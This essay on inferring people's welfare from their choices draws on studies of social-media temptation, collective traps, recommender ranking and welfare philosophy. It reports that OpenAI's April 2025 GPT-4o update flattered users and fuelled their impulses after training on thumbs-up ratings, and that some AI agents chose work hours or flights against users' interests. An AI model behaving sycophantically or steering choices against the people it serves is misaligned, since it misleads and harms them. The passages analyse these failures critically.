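Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *Welfare-Opaque Income*, work out the consequences for income tax. Suppose a student lets an agent accept delivery shifts for her and ends up working 30 hours a week. If she had chosen the hours herself, the pay from one more hour would just about make up for the effort, so working slightly less in response to a tax would barely affect her well-being. But if the agent chose the hours, working one hour less helps her if it accepted too many shifts and hurts her if it accepted too few. In all three cases, a tax office could see the same income and the same response to the tax.

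Income data alone cannot reveal the difference, which they measure by subtracting the burden of the effort needed to earn one more dollar from what the take-home part of that dollar is worth to the worker. The result is zero when the worker has chosen her own hours, negative when the agent has chosen too many hours for her, and positive when it has chosen too few.

Zhang and colleagues tested how agents behave by running five AI models 4,500 times on invented job choices. Each option listed weekly hours, income after tax, fatigue, unmet need and a score that stood for the worker's welfare. When told only to serve the worker, the models picked the option with the best score every time. When the instructions included a conflicting aim, Claude still mostly picked that option, GLM tended to choose lower incomes, GPT-mini tended to choose higher ones, and Qwen did some of each.

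The perfect result under simple instructions is less reassuring because the score was printed next to each option. The models' choices matched the score much less often when they had to calculate it from a formula, and almost never when they had only the underlying facts. A real agent has no printed score and has to work out what is good for the person, which is also what an observer hopes to learn from the record.

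An agent's mistakes can also become part of the evidence about what people want. As described earlier, some models recommended more expensive flights to wealthy users. If one of these models bought the tickets, an analyst who treated the purchases as the users' own choices would conclude that these users cared little about price. A recommender trained on the same records would probably repeat the mistake.

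Joan still chooses whether to keep using the agent, but that choice has all the weaknesses of retention. She may rarely look at what the agent buys, and she doesn't see the tickets it passed over. The agent should therefore keep a list of the options it rejected and why, and label its purchases as its own so that nobody later mistakes them for her choices. It should also let her decide sometimes. If she chooses from the full list for a random one in ten bookings, an observer can compare her choices with what the agent would have bought. Her cancellations are also useful evidence, but the bookings she leaves alone are weaker evidence because she may never have checked them.

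## Finding out why words and behaviour disagree

Joan says she wants to be asleep by eleven, but most nights she watches short videos on her phone until midnight. An observer who trusts her words will conclude that the video service harms her, while one who trusts her behaviour will conclude that she values the videos more than the sleep. A helper should find out why her words and behaviour disagree before choosing between these conclusions, because the right help depends on the cause.

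Joan may be giving in to temptation. She may be in a social trap, in which she watches only because her friends do and would be happier if none of them did. She may enjoy each video as it plays and think it worthless the next morning. Or the problem may be her words. She may say "eleven" because it sounds sensible, or she may not know how late she usually stays up.

| Explanation | What it predicts | A test |
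|---|---|---|
| Temptation | She wants to restrict her own future viewing, whatever other people do | Offer her a limit that she sets in advance and can't lift on the spot |
| Social trap | She doesn't want to stop alone but would like everyone to stop together | Ask what payment she would need to stop alone, then what she would pay or need for all her friends to stop too |
| Reaction of the moment | She approves of the choice when she makes it and regrets it later | Ask her to rate it immediately and again a week later |
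| Insincere or uninformed words | Her answer changes when it is private, when money depends on it or when she knows the facts | Show her a record of her viewing, then ask her anonymously |

Several of these can be true of the same person, so one positive test does not rule out the others.

### The refilled bowl of chips

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) opens with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips before she notices. Her host might conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, but she may be hoping that he will put it somewhere else. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been fine. The host means well, and his only mistake is to assume that she wants what she eats.

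Kleinberg and colleagues build a model of this for someone who watches a stream of items, such as videos. The viewer has an impulsive self, which reacts to the item in front of her, and a deliberate self, which looks ahead. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, she goes on to the next one automatically. If it doesn't, the deliberate self decides whether to leave. The deliberate self also decides whether to open the app at all. The model uses four quantities:

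- v is the average value of an item to the deliberate self while she still wants to watch.
- W is the value of what she could have done with the same time elsewhere.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the deliberate self wants more.
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

The deliberate self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. Once she has had enough, she still can't leave until an item fails to hook the impulsive self, which takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. These give her nothing and cost her W each. Her expected utility S and the expected number of items T are therefore

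S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

If S would be negative, she stays away and both are zero.

Suppose that for Joan q is 0.9, W is 1 and v is 1.5. She wants ten videos and gains 0.5 from each. If no video is moreish, she watches ten and her utility is 5. The service then switches to clips that are more gripping but no better, which raises p to 0.5. She now watches one unwanted video on average, so engagement rises to 11 videos and her utility falls to 4.

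But gripping clips may also be better. Suppose v rises to 1.8 as p increases. Joan again watches 11 videos, but she gains 0.8 from each of the ten she wanted and loses 1 on the other, so her utility rises from 5 to 7. The table continues both cases, with v equal to 1.5 + 0.6p in the last column.

| p | Videos watched | Utility if the clips are only more gripping | Utility if they are also better |
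|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 | 5.8 |

An engineer who sees only how many videos Joan watches can't tell which column she is in. If he raised p further, to 0.9, she would lose 9 and gain 5 from the merely gripping clips, so she would stop using the app. He would see her viewing climb steadily and then drop to nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of the heaviest users of social media suddenly delete their accounts.

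Engagement can also mislead when nobody is tempted. Suppose Joan wants to learn to make bread, and the service replaces a series of good lessons with a longer and weaker one. The value of each video falls to 1.2, while q rises to 0.95 because she takes longer to learn what she came for. With p at zero, she watches 20 videos instead of ten and gains 4 instead of 5. She wanted to watch every video, so a time limit would leave her worse off.

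Kleinberg and colleagues suggest detecting moreishness by asking people how much time they want to spend and comparing their answers with how much they do spend. If Joan wants ten videos and watches 14, the four extra ones imply that p is 0.8. A service could also ask people how satisfied they were after each visit, but the answers could be misleading. With p at 0.8 and q at 0.9, Joan's satisfaction would rise with length among her longer visits, because a longer visit usually means that she was interested for longer. The service might then conclude that its clips were harmless, although the unwanted ones take away four-fifths of what she gains. It would learn more by randomly giving some users less gripping clips and comparing the groups' satisfaction.

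The model assumes that the deliberate self's preferences are the person's real ones, which is a judgement about welfare that the data cannot establish. It also assumes that people accurately foresee the downsides of a visit.

### Limits that people set for themselves

People who know that they give in to temptation should want to limit their own choices. In 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested this with about 2,000 American adults who had Android phones (*Digital Addiction*, 2021). An app recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, this averaged 153 minutes a day.

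The researchers gave a randomly chosen 60% of participants a tool for setting a daily time limit on each app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day. Most people who reached a limit had to wait for extra time or could not get any. Nobody received money for setting limits, but in the last three weeks of the study 78% still had limits tight enough to cut into their earlier use. Over 12 weeks, the tool reduced use of the six apps by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

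Separately, the researchers offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These people cut their use by 56 minutes a day. They still used the apps 19 minutes less a day in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that, which suggests the use was partly habit.

The payments had the larger effect, but the limits are better evidence of temptation. Anyone might accept $2.50 to give up an hour of viewing that she values at less than that, even if she has no trouble with self-control. But someone who is happy with how much she watches has no reason to limit it unless she is paid to.

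Allcott and colleagues estimate that without self-control problems people would use the six apps 48 minutes (31%) less a day. This is more than double the 22-minute reduction measured with the limits, because their model also includes the effect of habit. Using the apps less today makes people want to use them less tomorrow. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how habits build up and fade. It could be too low, because it assumes the limits removed all temptation, and people often got round them. But people spent about 12 of the 22 minutes on other apps on the same phone, so a limit on videos might just leave Joan playing a game until midnight.

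The participants had answered an advertisement and were using their phones more than usual because of the pandemic. The researchers walked them through setting the limits, and think offering the tool alone would have had a smaller effect. TikTok was not among the six apps, so the figure may not apply to the services people find most tempting now.

Even if the 31% figure is right, more than two-thirds of the use would remain without temptation. A helper who finds that Joan is tempted should therefore give her viewing record less weight but not ignore it. The limits also reduced the signs of addiction that people reported, such as using their phones longer than they intended, but any effect on their overall well-being was too small to distinguish from zero.

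### Using a service one would rather nobody used

In the experiment that paid people to leave Facebook, participants asked for about $100 to stay off it for four weeks, although leaving made them slightly happier on average. One possible reason is that they found Facebook tempting. Another is that each of them expected to leave while all their friends stayed.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, separate the value of using a service from the cost of being left out. Let u(1, X) be a person's utility if she uses the service and a share X of other people do too, and u(0, X) her utility if she alone stays off it. If the service did not exist, her utility would be u(0, 0), which they set at zero. For a free service, she is in a trap if

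u(1, X) − u(0, X) > 0 and u(1, X) < 0.

The first condition means that she is better off using the service than staying off it while others use it. The second means that she would be better off still if the service did not exist. Ordinary consumer surplus measures only the first difference, so a service can increase its measured surplus by making life worse for people who don't use it.

To measure both, Bursztyn and colleagues recruited American college students in the summer of 2023, with 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users in the final samples. They used a version of the random-price method described earlier for the $12 record to ask three questions about deactivating an account for four weeks. The first asked how much money a student would need to leave the platform by themselves. The second asked how much they would need if the researchers had asked all participating students at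 their university to leave for money. The third asked whether they would prefer all those accounts, including their own, to be active or deactivated, and how much money it would take to change that choice.

| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed once others had been asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
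| Share who preferred everyone to leave, without payment | 60% | 46% |

On average, then, TikTok users were $24 worse off than if everyone had left. Leaving alone would have made them another $55 worse off, for a total of $79 compared with everyone leaving. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked users who would rather live without the platform why they still used it, the most common reason they gave was fear of missing out.

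Temptation alone can't easily explain these answers. A student who only wanted to escape a tempting app could have agreed to quit it on their own without payment, but about 90% of users wanted money to do so. To check whether students just disliked seeing other people on their phones, Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment with map apps. Users put a clearly positive value on everyone keeping those.

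The evidence is better for TikTok than for Instagram, where the average was close to zero and the median user would have needed about $10 to accept a shutdown. There are also reasons to doubt the exact amounts. Bursztyn and colleagues told students that the joint deactivation would go ahead only if two-thirds of their university signed up. Students asked about Instagram put the chance of this at 45% on average, but no university reached two-thirds. Many users also refused to take part in a deactivation study. Among Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed, so the trap is probably less common among users in general than in the sample.

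A helper who mistakes a trap for temptation could easily do harm. If Joan watches the videos mainly to follow her friends' conversations, a strict limit will leave her out of those conversations, and she will rightly resent it.

### What people liked at the time

A person can react sincerely to something and think differently a little later. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking relied on predictions of ten kinds of reaction to a tweet, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on it for two minutes. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this kind of personalised ranking than with tweets in chronological order. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, checked whether users also said they wanted the tweets the ranking selected.

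In February 2023, 806 users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. A user who follows angry people will see angry tweets in any order, so comparing the two lists shows what the ranking adds. The users then went through the tweets from both lists in random order and said, for each one, what emotions the writer expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

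The tweets chosen by the ranking expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking chose. But the chosen tweets made readers happier as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious, so the ranking was not just showing people tweets they hated.

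Milli and colleagues designed the audit to test whether such rankings exploit automatic reactions that people would not endorse on reflection. Their results fit this idea, but they also fit others. Someone who replies "This is false" to a tweet has not asked for more like it. If Twitter counted her reply as a sign of interest, it misinterpreted the reply, and she never changed her mind. People may also enjoy hostile tweets but not like to admit it in a survey. Asking the same users again a week later, and asking some of them anonymously, would help distinguish these explanations.

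A clear recent example of a company relying on immediate approval is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with people too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to restore the previous version on 28 April.

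When OpenAI trains a model by reinforcement learning, it combines several signals to score each answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's changes, taken together, weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. It notes that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

OpenAI repeated the mistake when it tested the new model before release. It gave the model to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used it. These users seemed to like the model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the users' response. OpenAI now says this was "the wrong call". Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

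A thumbs-up is neither a stated goal nor a considered choice, because it doesn't record what the user was trying to do and she gives up nothing by pressing it. She also presses it before she knows how the answer will turn out. Suppose Joan writes a furious letter to her landlord and ChatGPT tells her it is powerful and fair. She presses thumbs-up and sends the letter. A week later the landlord refuses to renew her lease. She would now rate the answer much lower, but nobody asks her to rate it again.

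OpenAI's accounts show that approval in the moment can mislead a developer, but they are weaker evidence about how individual users change their minds. The company published no figures, and the update combined several changes, so the ratings may have been only part of the cause. The users who complained may also have been different people from those who pressed thumbs-up. OpenAI could have tested whether users changed their minds by showing some of them their own rated conversations a week later and asking them to rate the answers again.

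### When the words are at fault

In other cases, the behaviour is a better guide than the words. Joan may be trying to please her doctor when she says she wants to be asleep by eleven. If she gives a later time in an anonymous questionnaire, or turns down a free tool that would switch off her videos at half past ten, she probably doesn't mind staying up as much as she said.

More than half of the participants in the phone study made a complaint of this kind, saying at the start that they used their phones too much. Many of these complaints must have been sincere, since most people with access to the limits went on using them for weeks. But people were poor at saying which remedy they wanted. Before the experiment, only 23% said they were moderately or very interested in setting limits, yet 78% of the group with the tool later kept them. A company that had only asked people about the tool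 might have decided not to build it.

People can also be wrong about the facts their answers depend on. Allcott and colleagues asked participants to predict how much they would use the six apps, with a reward of $1 or $5 for accuracy. Those with neither limits nor payments underestimated their use by only about six minutes a day, or 4%, but the researchers had just told everyone their recent average. Without such a reminder, Joan's guess about her bedtime could be much further off, so a helper should show her the past month's record before asking whether she wants to change it.

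Sometimes words and choices seem to conflict only because people are answering different questions. In the college study, 60% of TikTok users chose a joint deactivation when money could depend on the choice, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok. For Instagram the pattern was reversed, as 46% chose deactivation and 57% preferred a world without it. If people were only exaggerating their dislike of social media, their words should have been more negative than their choices for both apps. The deactivation choice covered four weeks at one university, while the other question was about the whole world for good. A student could easily want a month's break from TikTok without wanting to abolish it.

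### Remedies that fit the cause

If people's reactions differ from what they would choose on reflection, a recommender system can learn from their considered choices instead. For *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues built one system that recommended what people would actually pick and another that recommended what they would ideally like to pick. In an experiment with 6,488 people, those who got the ideal recommendations clicked somewhat less, but they were more likely to feel better off and to think their time was well spent. They were also willing to pay more for the service and more likely to say they would use it again.

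This suggests that a company would not necessarily lose by giving up some clicks. But apart from the clicks, these outcomes are mostly what people reported soon after using the system. Someone who has just seen recommendations that match her ideals may feel good about them and still go back to the other kind the next evening. A trial over several months, with real subscriptions, would be more convincing.

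A large service can't ask everyone about everything, so it has to predict most of the answers. In *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive at the company, explains how YouTube does this. It asks some viewers to rate a video they have watched from one to five stars, and counts only four or five stars as time well spent. It trains a model on some of these answers to predict what other viewers would have said, and uses the rest to check the predictions.

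The ranking can then combine the two kinds of evidence. Suppose Joan has a 30% chance of clicking on a celebrity clip and, if she watches it, a 20% chance of saying it was worth her time. For a bread-making lesson, the chances are 15% and 80%. The clip ranks first by clicks, but the lesson ranks first by the chance that she both clicks and says it was worth her time, which is 12% for the lesson (0.15 × 0.8) and 6% for the clip (0.3 × 0.2).

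Predicted survey answers can be biased because the people who fill in surveys may differ from those who don't. A model that predicts mainly from clicks and viewing time may also bring back the bias that the survey was meant to remove. A rating given straight after a video reflects an immediate reaction, so a service should also ask some people days later.

Milli and colleagues explored what such a ranking would do on Twitter by selecting the collected tweets that each user said they valued most. These tweets contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the ones Twitter's ranking chose. But the selection may also have favoured tweets that agreed with the user's own politics, so people who get the feed they ask for may hear less from the other side. Nobody used this feed in daily life, so the audit can't show how it would have affected users over time.

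A later field experiment did change what people saw as they used the site. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) raised or lowered the number of hostile political posts in the feeds of 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) for ten days. This moved users' feelings about the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The change is modest, but it confirms that ranking can affect how people feel about their opponents. But the researchers chose which posts to move, so the experiment does not show what happens when users' own stated preferences determine the ranking.

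The usual remedies for temptation are limits and breaks, and the two-selves model shows when breaks help. Suppose one item in ten in Joan's feed is a reminder to take a break, which has no value, never hooks her and never satisfies her wish to watch. When v is 1.5 and p is 0.8, the reminders lower the average v to 1.35 and p to 0.72, and raise q to 0.91. Her utility rises from 1 to about 1.3. If the videos were not moreish at all, the same reminders would lower her utility from 5 to about 3.9, because they would interrupt something she was enjoying. A service should therefore let people choose their breaks, or test breaks on a random group first.

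None of these changes would free someone from a social trap. Joan might give every video five stars, stay within her limit and still wish her friends had never heard of the service. She needs them to leave with her, for example by agreeing to take the same month off. A law can get many more people to leave together. Since December 2025, Australia has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. If many of those children were in a trap, and most of their friends really do leave, they should mind the ban less than other children mind a ban imposed only by their own parents.

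For chatbots, OpenAI has said it will give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, test specifically for sycophancy and let testers' doubts block a release even when the ratings look good. These are sensible responses to what went wrong in April 2025, but users can still be satisfied because the chatbot flatters them. When the advice leads to an event the user can check, such as a landlord's reply, it would be better to ask the user what happened.

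## Choosing the standard when the disagreement remains

Joan's brother Neil says he wants to read in the evenings. He buys novels and starts them, but most nights he watches videos about people restoring old boats until he goes to bed. A friend who wants to help has already looked into the usual causes of the mismatch. Neil knows how much he watches, and none of his friends follow the same videos. He tried a time limit for a month, then dropped it without much feeling either way. After thinking it over for a weekend, he says he doesn't know whether he prefers reading or watching.

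The friend could collect more evidence, but she also has to decide what it should be evidence of. Whether the video service has helped Neil depends on what it means for an evening to go well for him, and economists and philosophers disagree about that.

### Letting his choices decide

The simplest view is that the videos were better for Neil because he chose them when he could have read. The main argument for this view is that it respects him, since nobody else gets to say that novels are good for people and boat videos are not. Thoma (2020) calls this the anti-paternalist ideal and asks how welfare economics can keep to it when people choose differently in different contexts.

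Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, rejects choice as the standard but describes its advantages fairly. Choices contain fine detail about how each person wants to live and cover every part of life. They show what people do when they have to give something up. People who aren't eloquent or introspective can still make them, which matters a great deal for a taste like Joan's.

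Critics answer that people often choose things that do them no good. As Edelman points out, Samuelson himself wrote in 1938 that his theory of consumer choice did not address the problem of welfare, except by revealing confusion in the older theory. Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, adds that people sometimes accept a harm to spare someone else, as Joan might if she flew home out of duty. This doesn't explain Neil's choice, because he watches the videos only for his own sake.

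Neil's case raises a different problem because his choices conflict with each other. On Saturday he pays $20 for a novel, and on Tuesday at nine he leaves it on the shelf. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a field experiment in which workers picked a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often, even when the delivery time was the same. In another experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Both differences are hard to justify, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

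A defender of choice can reply that Neil's options were different on the two days. Hausman treats bread with butter and bread without butter as different breakfasts, and reading when rested and reading after a day of meetings could likewise be different evenings. This makes Neil consistent, but if every change of circumstance creates a new option, his choices can never contradict each other. It also gives a lot of power to whoever designs the circumstances. If the service starts playing the next video automatically and Neil keeps watching, the new design meets the standard just as the old one did.

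### Removing the mistakes first

Most behavioural economists would discount choices that rest on mistakes. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised this approach, ask what people would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues call the approach preference purification, a term they take from Hausman. The aim is to correct Neil's errors while still judging his life by his own opinion of it.

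Purification works well when nobody would dispute that the person made a mistake. In some energy markets, companies sell identical electricity under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to find the cheapest. We can safely assume they would rather pay less. Similarly, if Neil were paying for the same videos through two subscriptions, his friend could justifiably cancel one.

The difficulty begins when the person has to weigh one good thing against another. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays at the front of the counter, and SuperReasoner, who is exactly like Joe except that he has perfect information, memory and self-control. SuperReasoner knows how much he would enjoy the cake and what it would do to his health, but he may still not know how much enjoyment should count against health. If his reasoning leaves the matter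 open, he breaks no rule by following his inclination, which is the same as Joe's. So he too may take whatever is at the front.

Infante and colleagues conclude that purification assumes an "inner rational agent", a consistent chooser whose decisions are distorted by psychological errors, and that we have no general reason to expect one to exist. Their argument fits Neil closely, because his friend could correct every false belief Neil has about boats and novels and still find that he has no settled preference.

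Hausman replied that we can sometimes tell what matters most to a person without assuming an inner agent. If Joe cares about his health in general and deeply regrets his sugar binges, he probably really prefers fruit. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answered that Joe regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror, but in the cafeteria he would have regretted not having enough money to buy it. Asking Joe which regret reflects his true self may not help, because his answer could also depend on where he is when he is asked.

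Hausman seems right about some people and Infante and colleagues about others. Someone who regrets eating cake when they look in the mirror, when they are at work and even while they are eating the next slice has given good evidence that eating it is a mistake. Neil hasn't given such evidence, because his regret depends on the situation. On Sunday morning, looking at his unread novels, he is sorry he watched the videos, but on Tuesday night he would be sorry if he had left his phone at work and couldn't watch them.

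*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification in another way. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. If someone firmly believes that reading is better for her and intends to read, but then watches videos, her attitudes clash. We can say so without imagining a perfect reasoner inside her. But she could remove the clash by giving up either the intention or the videos, so coherence alone doesn't show which she should give up. Neil's case is different because he has no firm belief that conflicts with watching videos.

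Some economists have tried to make purification exact. Infante and colleagues describe a proposal by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker (2001) for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient has given inconsistent answers to survey questions about risky treatments. An analyst uses them to estimate how far she distorts probabilities and how much more weight she gives to losses than to equal gains. The analyst then removes both distortions and recommends the treatment that the corrected model ranks highest.

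The doctor has to choose somehow, and this method at least makes its assumptions explicit. But it treats every departure from the standard theory as an error, and even Hausman considers it question-begging. An analyst could similarly estimate how much extra weight Neil gives to whatever is easy when he is tired and set that extra weight to zero, but nothing Neil has said or done shows that zero is correct.

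Recommender systems make it even harder to find a preference that is Neil's alone. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2025) argues that such systems can influence who people are as well as what they do. If two years of boat videos have made Neil a man who loves boats, his preferences after careful thought may partly come from the feed.

### Ranking only what never reverses

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel avoid assuming a hidden preference. As Infante and colleagues explain, the two economists separate the objects a person chooses between from the "ancillary conditions", features of the situation that may affect the choice but shouldn't affect its value. They rank one object above another only if the person prefers it under all these conditions. An evaluator may also exclude "suspect" choices, made when something impaired the person's ability to pay attention, process information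 or carry out a decision.

Suppose Neil's friend offers him pairs of options for the evening in four conditions, and he chooses as follows.

| When he chooses | Novel or boat videos | Boat videos or shopping channel | Novel or shopping channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday morning, planning the week | Novel | Boat videos | Novel |
| Weekday evening, screens off | Novel | Boat videos | Novel |
| Weekday evening, screen already playing | Boat videos | Boat videos | Novel |
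| Weekday evening, after two sleepless nights | Boat videos | Boat videos | Shopping channel |

He prefers boat videos to the shopping channel in all four conditions, but no other pair has a consistent winner. If his friend excludes the sleepless evening, the novel also ranks above the shopping channel. She can rank the novel against the boat videos only if she also excludes the evening when the screen was already playing, and then the novel ranks higher.

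So the comparison she cares about depends entirely on whether a playing screen impairs Neil's attention or is just part of an ordinary evening. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that the theory can't be used to decide this, because deciding which conditions are ancillary takes a judgement about what is good for people that their choices don't supply.

They are right, but others can at least see the judgement. Neil's friend can report the ranking with and without the disputed evenings to show how much it depends on them. The result that needs no exclusions is also useful. Replacing the boat videos with a shopping channel would make Neil worse off in every condition she tried.

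The same method can give a range of values in dollars. Suppose Neil would give up the service for $5 a month when he plans his week on Sunday, but would want $40 on a Tuesday night. If his other answers fall in between, his friend can conclude that the service is worth more than $4 and less than $41 a month to him. She can't narrow the range without deciding whether his Sunday or Tuesday answer should count for more.

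### Treating preferences as evidence

Hausman thinks preferences are good evidence of welfare under three conditions, which Fanciullo sets out: the person must know enough about her options, judge them well and choose for her own benefit. Romeo failed the first condition because he wrongly believed that Juliet was dead. Hausman does not think welfare consists in satisfied preferences, even informed and rational ones. He offers no complete theory of welfare and relies instead on platitudes that hardly anyone disputes, such as that good friends and adequate food usually make a life better.

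This view suits Neil in one respect, because it doesn't require him to have a preference. Hausman writes that ranking everything one might choose would be a remarkable intellectual achievement, and that incomplete preferences are still preferences. Neil's friend can therefore stop looking for a hidden ranking and ask whether Neil sleeps well, sees people and is in reasonable spirits.

The third condition may also cast doubt on Neil's wish to read. If he wants to read mainly because he thinks an educated man should, she can learn from the wish what he expects of himself, but not much about what would benefit him.

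The platitudes don't settle every case. If Neil goes to bed at the same time and sees his friends as often whether he reads novels or watches videos, they don't favour either activity. Fanciullo looks for a deeper explanation in two senses of "prefer", taken from the philosopher Chris Heathwood. A man who goes to the dentist has a behavioural preference for going, because he goes, but he has no genuine preference for it, because nothing about it attracts him. On Fanciullo's account, people become at least somewhat better off whenever a genuine preference appears to them to be satisfied.

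So Neil's friend would do better to ask whether he looks forward to the boats or merely puts them on than to ask "Which do you prefer?" But Fanciullo concedes that choices are poor evidence of genuine preferences and that people are often wrong about their own feelings, so he has no reliable way to measure those preferences. He also accepts that someone who takes an addictive drug may be better off at that moment. An evaluator would therefore have to add up Neil's good moments over months or years rather than rely on his enthusiasm on one evening.

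A defender of Hausman could say that nobody needs a theory of welfare to know that sleep is good for Neil. That is enough to judge the videos if they keep him up until two. If they don't, his friend has to rely on something more disputed or accept that she can't tell whether they are bad for him.

### Judging by opportunities

Sugden, a critic of purification, proposes to stop using preferences as the standard. He holds that for each citizen "more opportunity for that person is better than less" (quoted in Fanciullo). Collins, in *Robert Sugden’s The Community of Advantage*, describes Sugden's aim as replacing the utilitarian basis of economics with contractarianism. Roughly, a contractarian asks whether each person could agree to an arrangement, while a utilitarian adds up its effects on everyone's welfare.

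By this standard, the service has helped Neil if it added boat videos to what he could do in the evening and took nothing away. Nobody has to find out what he prefers. His friend would check whether Neil can turn off automatic play, cancel without a fee and still get novels.

Fanciullo objects that this mistakes a means for an end. Someone who has every opportunity but sleeps through her whole life surely has a worse life than someone who uses the same opportunities to get things she loves. Sugden could answer that he is proposing a standard for public arrangements and leaving each person to decide how well her own life has gone. This is a good answer for a government, but less so for Neil's friend, who is trying to find out how well his evenings are going.

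It is also unclear how to count opportunities over time. A lock that closes the app at ten gives Neil a new option on Sunday, when he can set it, and removes the option of using the app at five past ten on Tuesday. To count the lock as a gain, an evaluator has to let Neil's decision on Sunday override what he wants on Tuesday, and the same difficulty arose with purification.

The standard does better with the social trap described earlier, in which students used TikTok but would rather that everyone left. Besides individual options, Sugden wants people to have as much opportunity as possible to make voluntary agreements with each other. The students had no practical way to agree to leave together, and Sugden can count that as a missing opportunity. He therefore need not call TikTok an improvement just because it gave each of them another option.

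### Looking for something steadier than a preference

In *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics*, DesRoches returns to Joe in the cafeteria and supposes that he is committed to his health. Joe cares about his health from one month to the next, believes he has good reasons to, and still approves of caring about it when he thinks it over. He makes a plan for many lunches based on this commitment. DesRoches takes choices that fit the plan as evidence that Joe is better off, but doesn't claim that welfare consists in following it.

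A plan of this kind can include some cake. Joe's diet is still healthy if he eats fruit at 99 lunches out of 100, although DesRoches admits that nobody can say exactly how many lapses are too many. Joe may also depart from the plan when his craving is strong enough, and DesRoches adapts a test for this from the philosopher David Gauthier. A craving is strong enough if Joe would be willing to give in to every craving that strong.

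Suppose Neil is committed to reading, and in 100 evenings he is ordinarily tired on 70 and exhausted on five. If he put on a video whenever he was ordinarily tired, he would miss 70 evenings of reading, and he would presumably reject that policy. So ordinary tiredness is a poor reason to put on a video, even on an evening when it feels like a good reason. If he did so only when exhausted, he would miss just five evenings, which he might well accept.

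DesRoches argues that Joe is better off sticking to his plan through resolve than taking precautions, such as drinking a litre of water before lunch to reduce his cravings. Joe eats the same lunch either way, and drinking the water is unpleasant. But this holds only if Joe can keep his resolve, and DesRoches sets aside the debate about when people can. Most participants in the phone study kept limits on their phone use for weeks, which suggests that many people would rather take precautions.

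The account is good advice for someone with a clear commitment. Joan, who wants to be asleep by eleven, may be such a person. DesRoches acknowledges that the account covers only people with a value commitment, who typically recognise that they have a self-control problem. Neil is unsure, and he may have no commitment that the videos violate.

Edelman's interview method is based on his view that a person's values show in what she habitually looks for, such as chances to be witty with colleagues or honest with friends. He calls such a habit an attentional policy. It counts as a value if she adopted it because it seems to be part of a good friendship or a good life, and not merely because it gets her something else. To check this, Edelman suggests asking whether she would be glad to have a clone do it for her. A man who chooses his words carefully so that his boss won't fire him would happily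 let the clone do it, but a woman who values being honest with her friends would want to do it herself.

Neil's friend could ask whether he would take a pill that left him as if he had read the novel. If he would, he probably wants to have something to say at dinner, and reading is only a means to that. If he would rather read it, reading may be one of his values. She should ask the same about the boats, because he may care about watching someone do patient work and have no interest in a summary of how the boat turned out.

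Edelman would count only "meaningful" choices, those that people reach by looking for what they value. His example is Janet, who takes a soul-crushing job to feed her children. If she was searching for ways to take responsibility for her family, her choice expresses a value. If she was searching for any job, her choice mostly shows that she was desperate, and her employer should get little credit for it.

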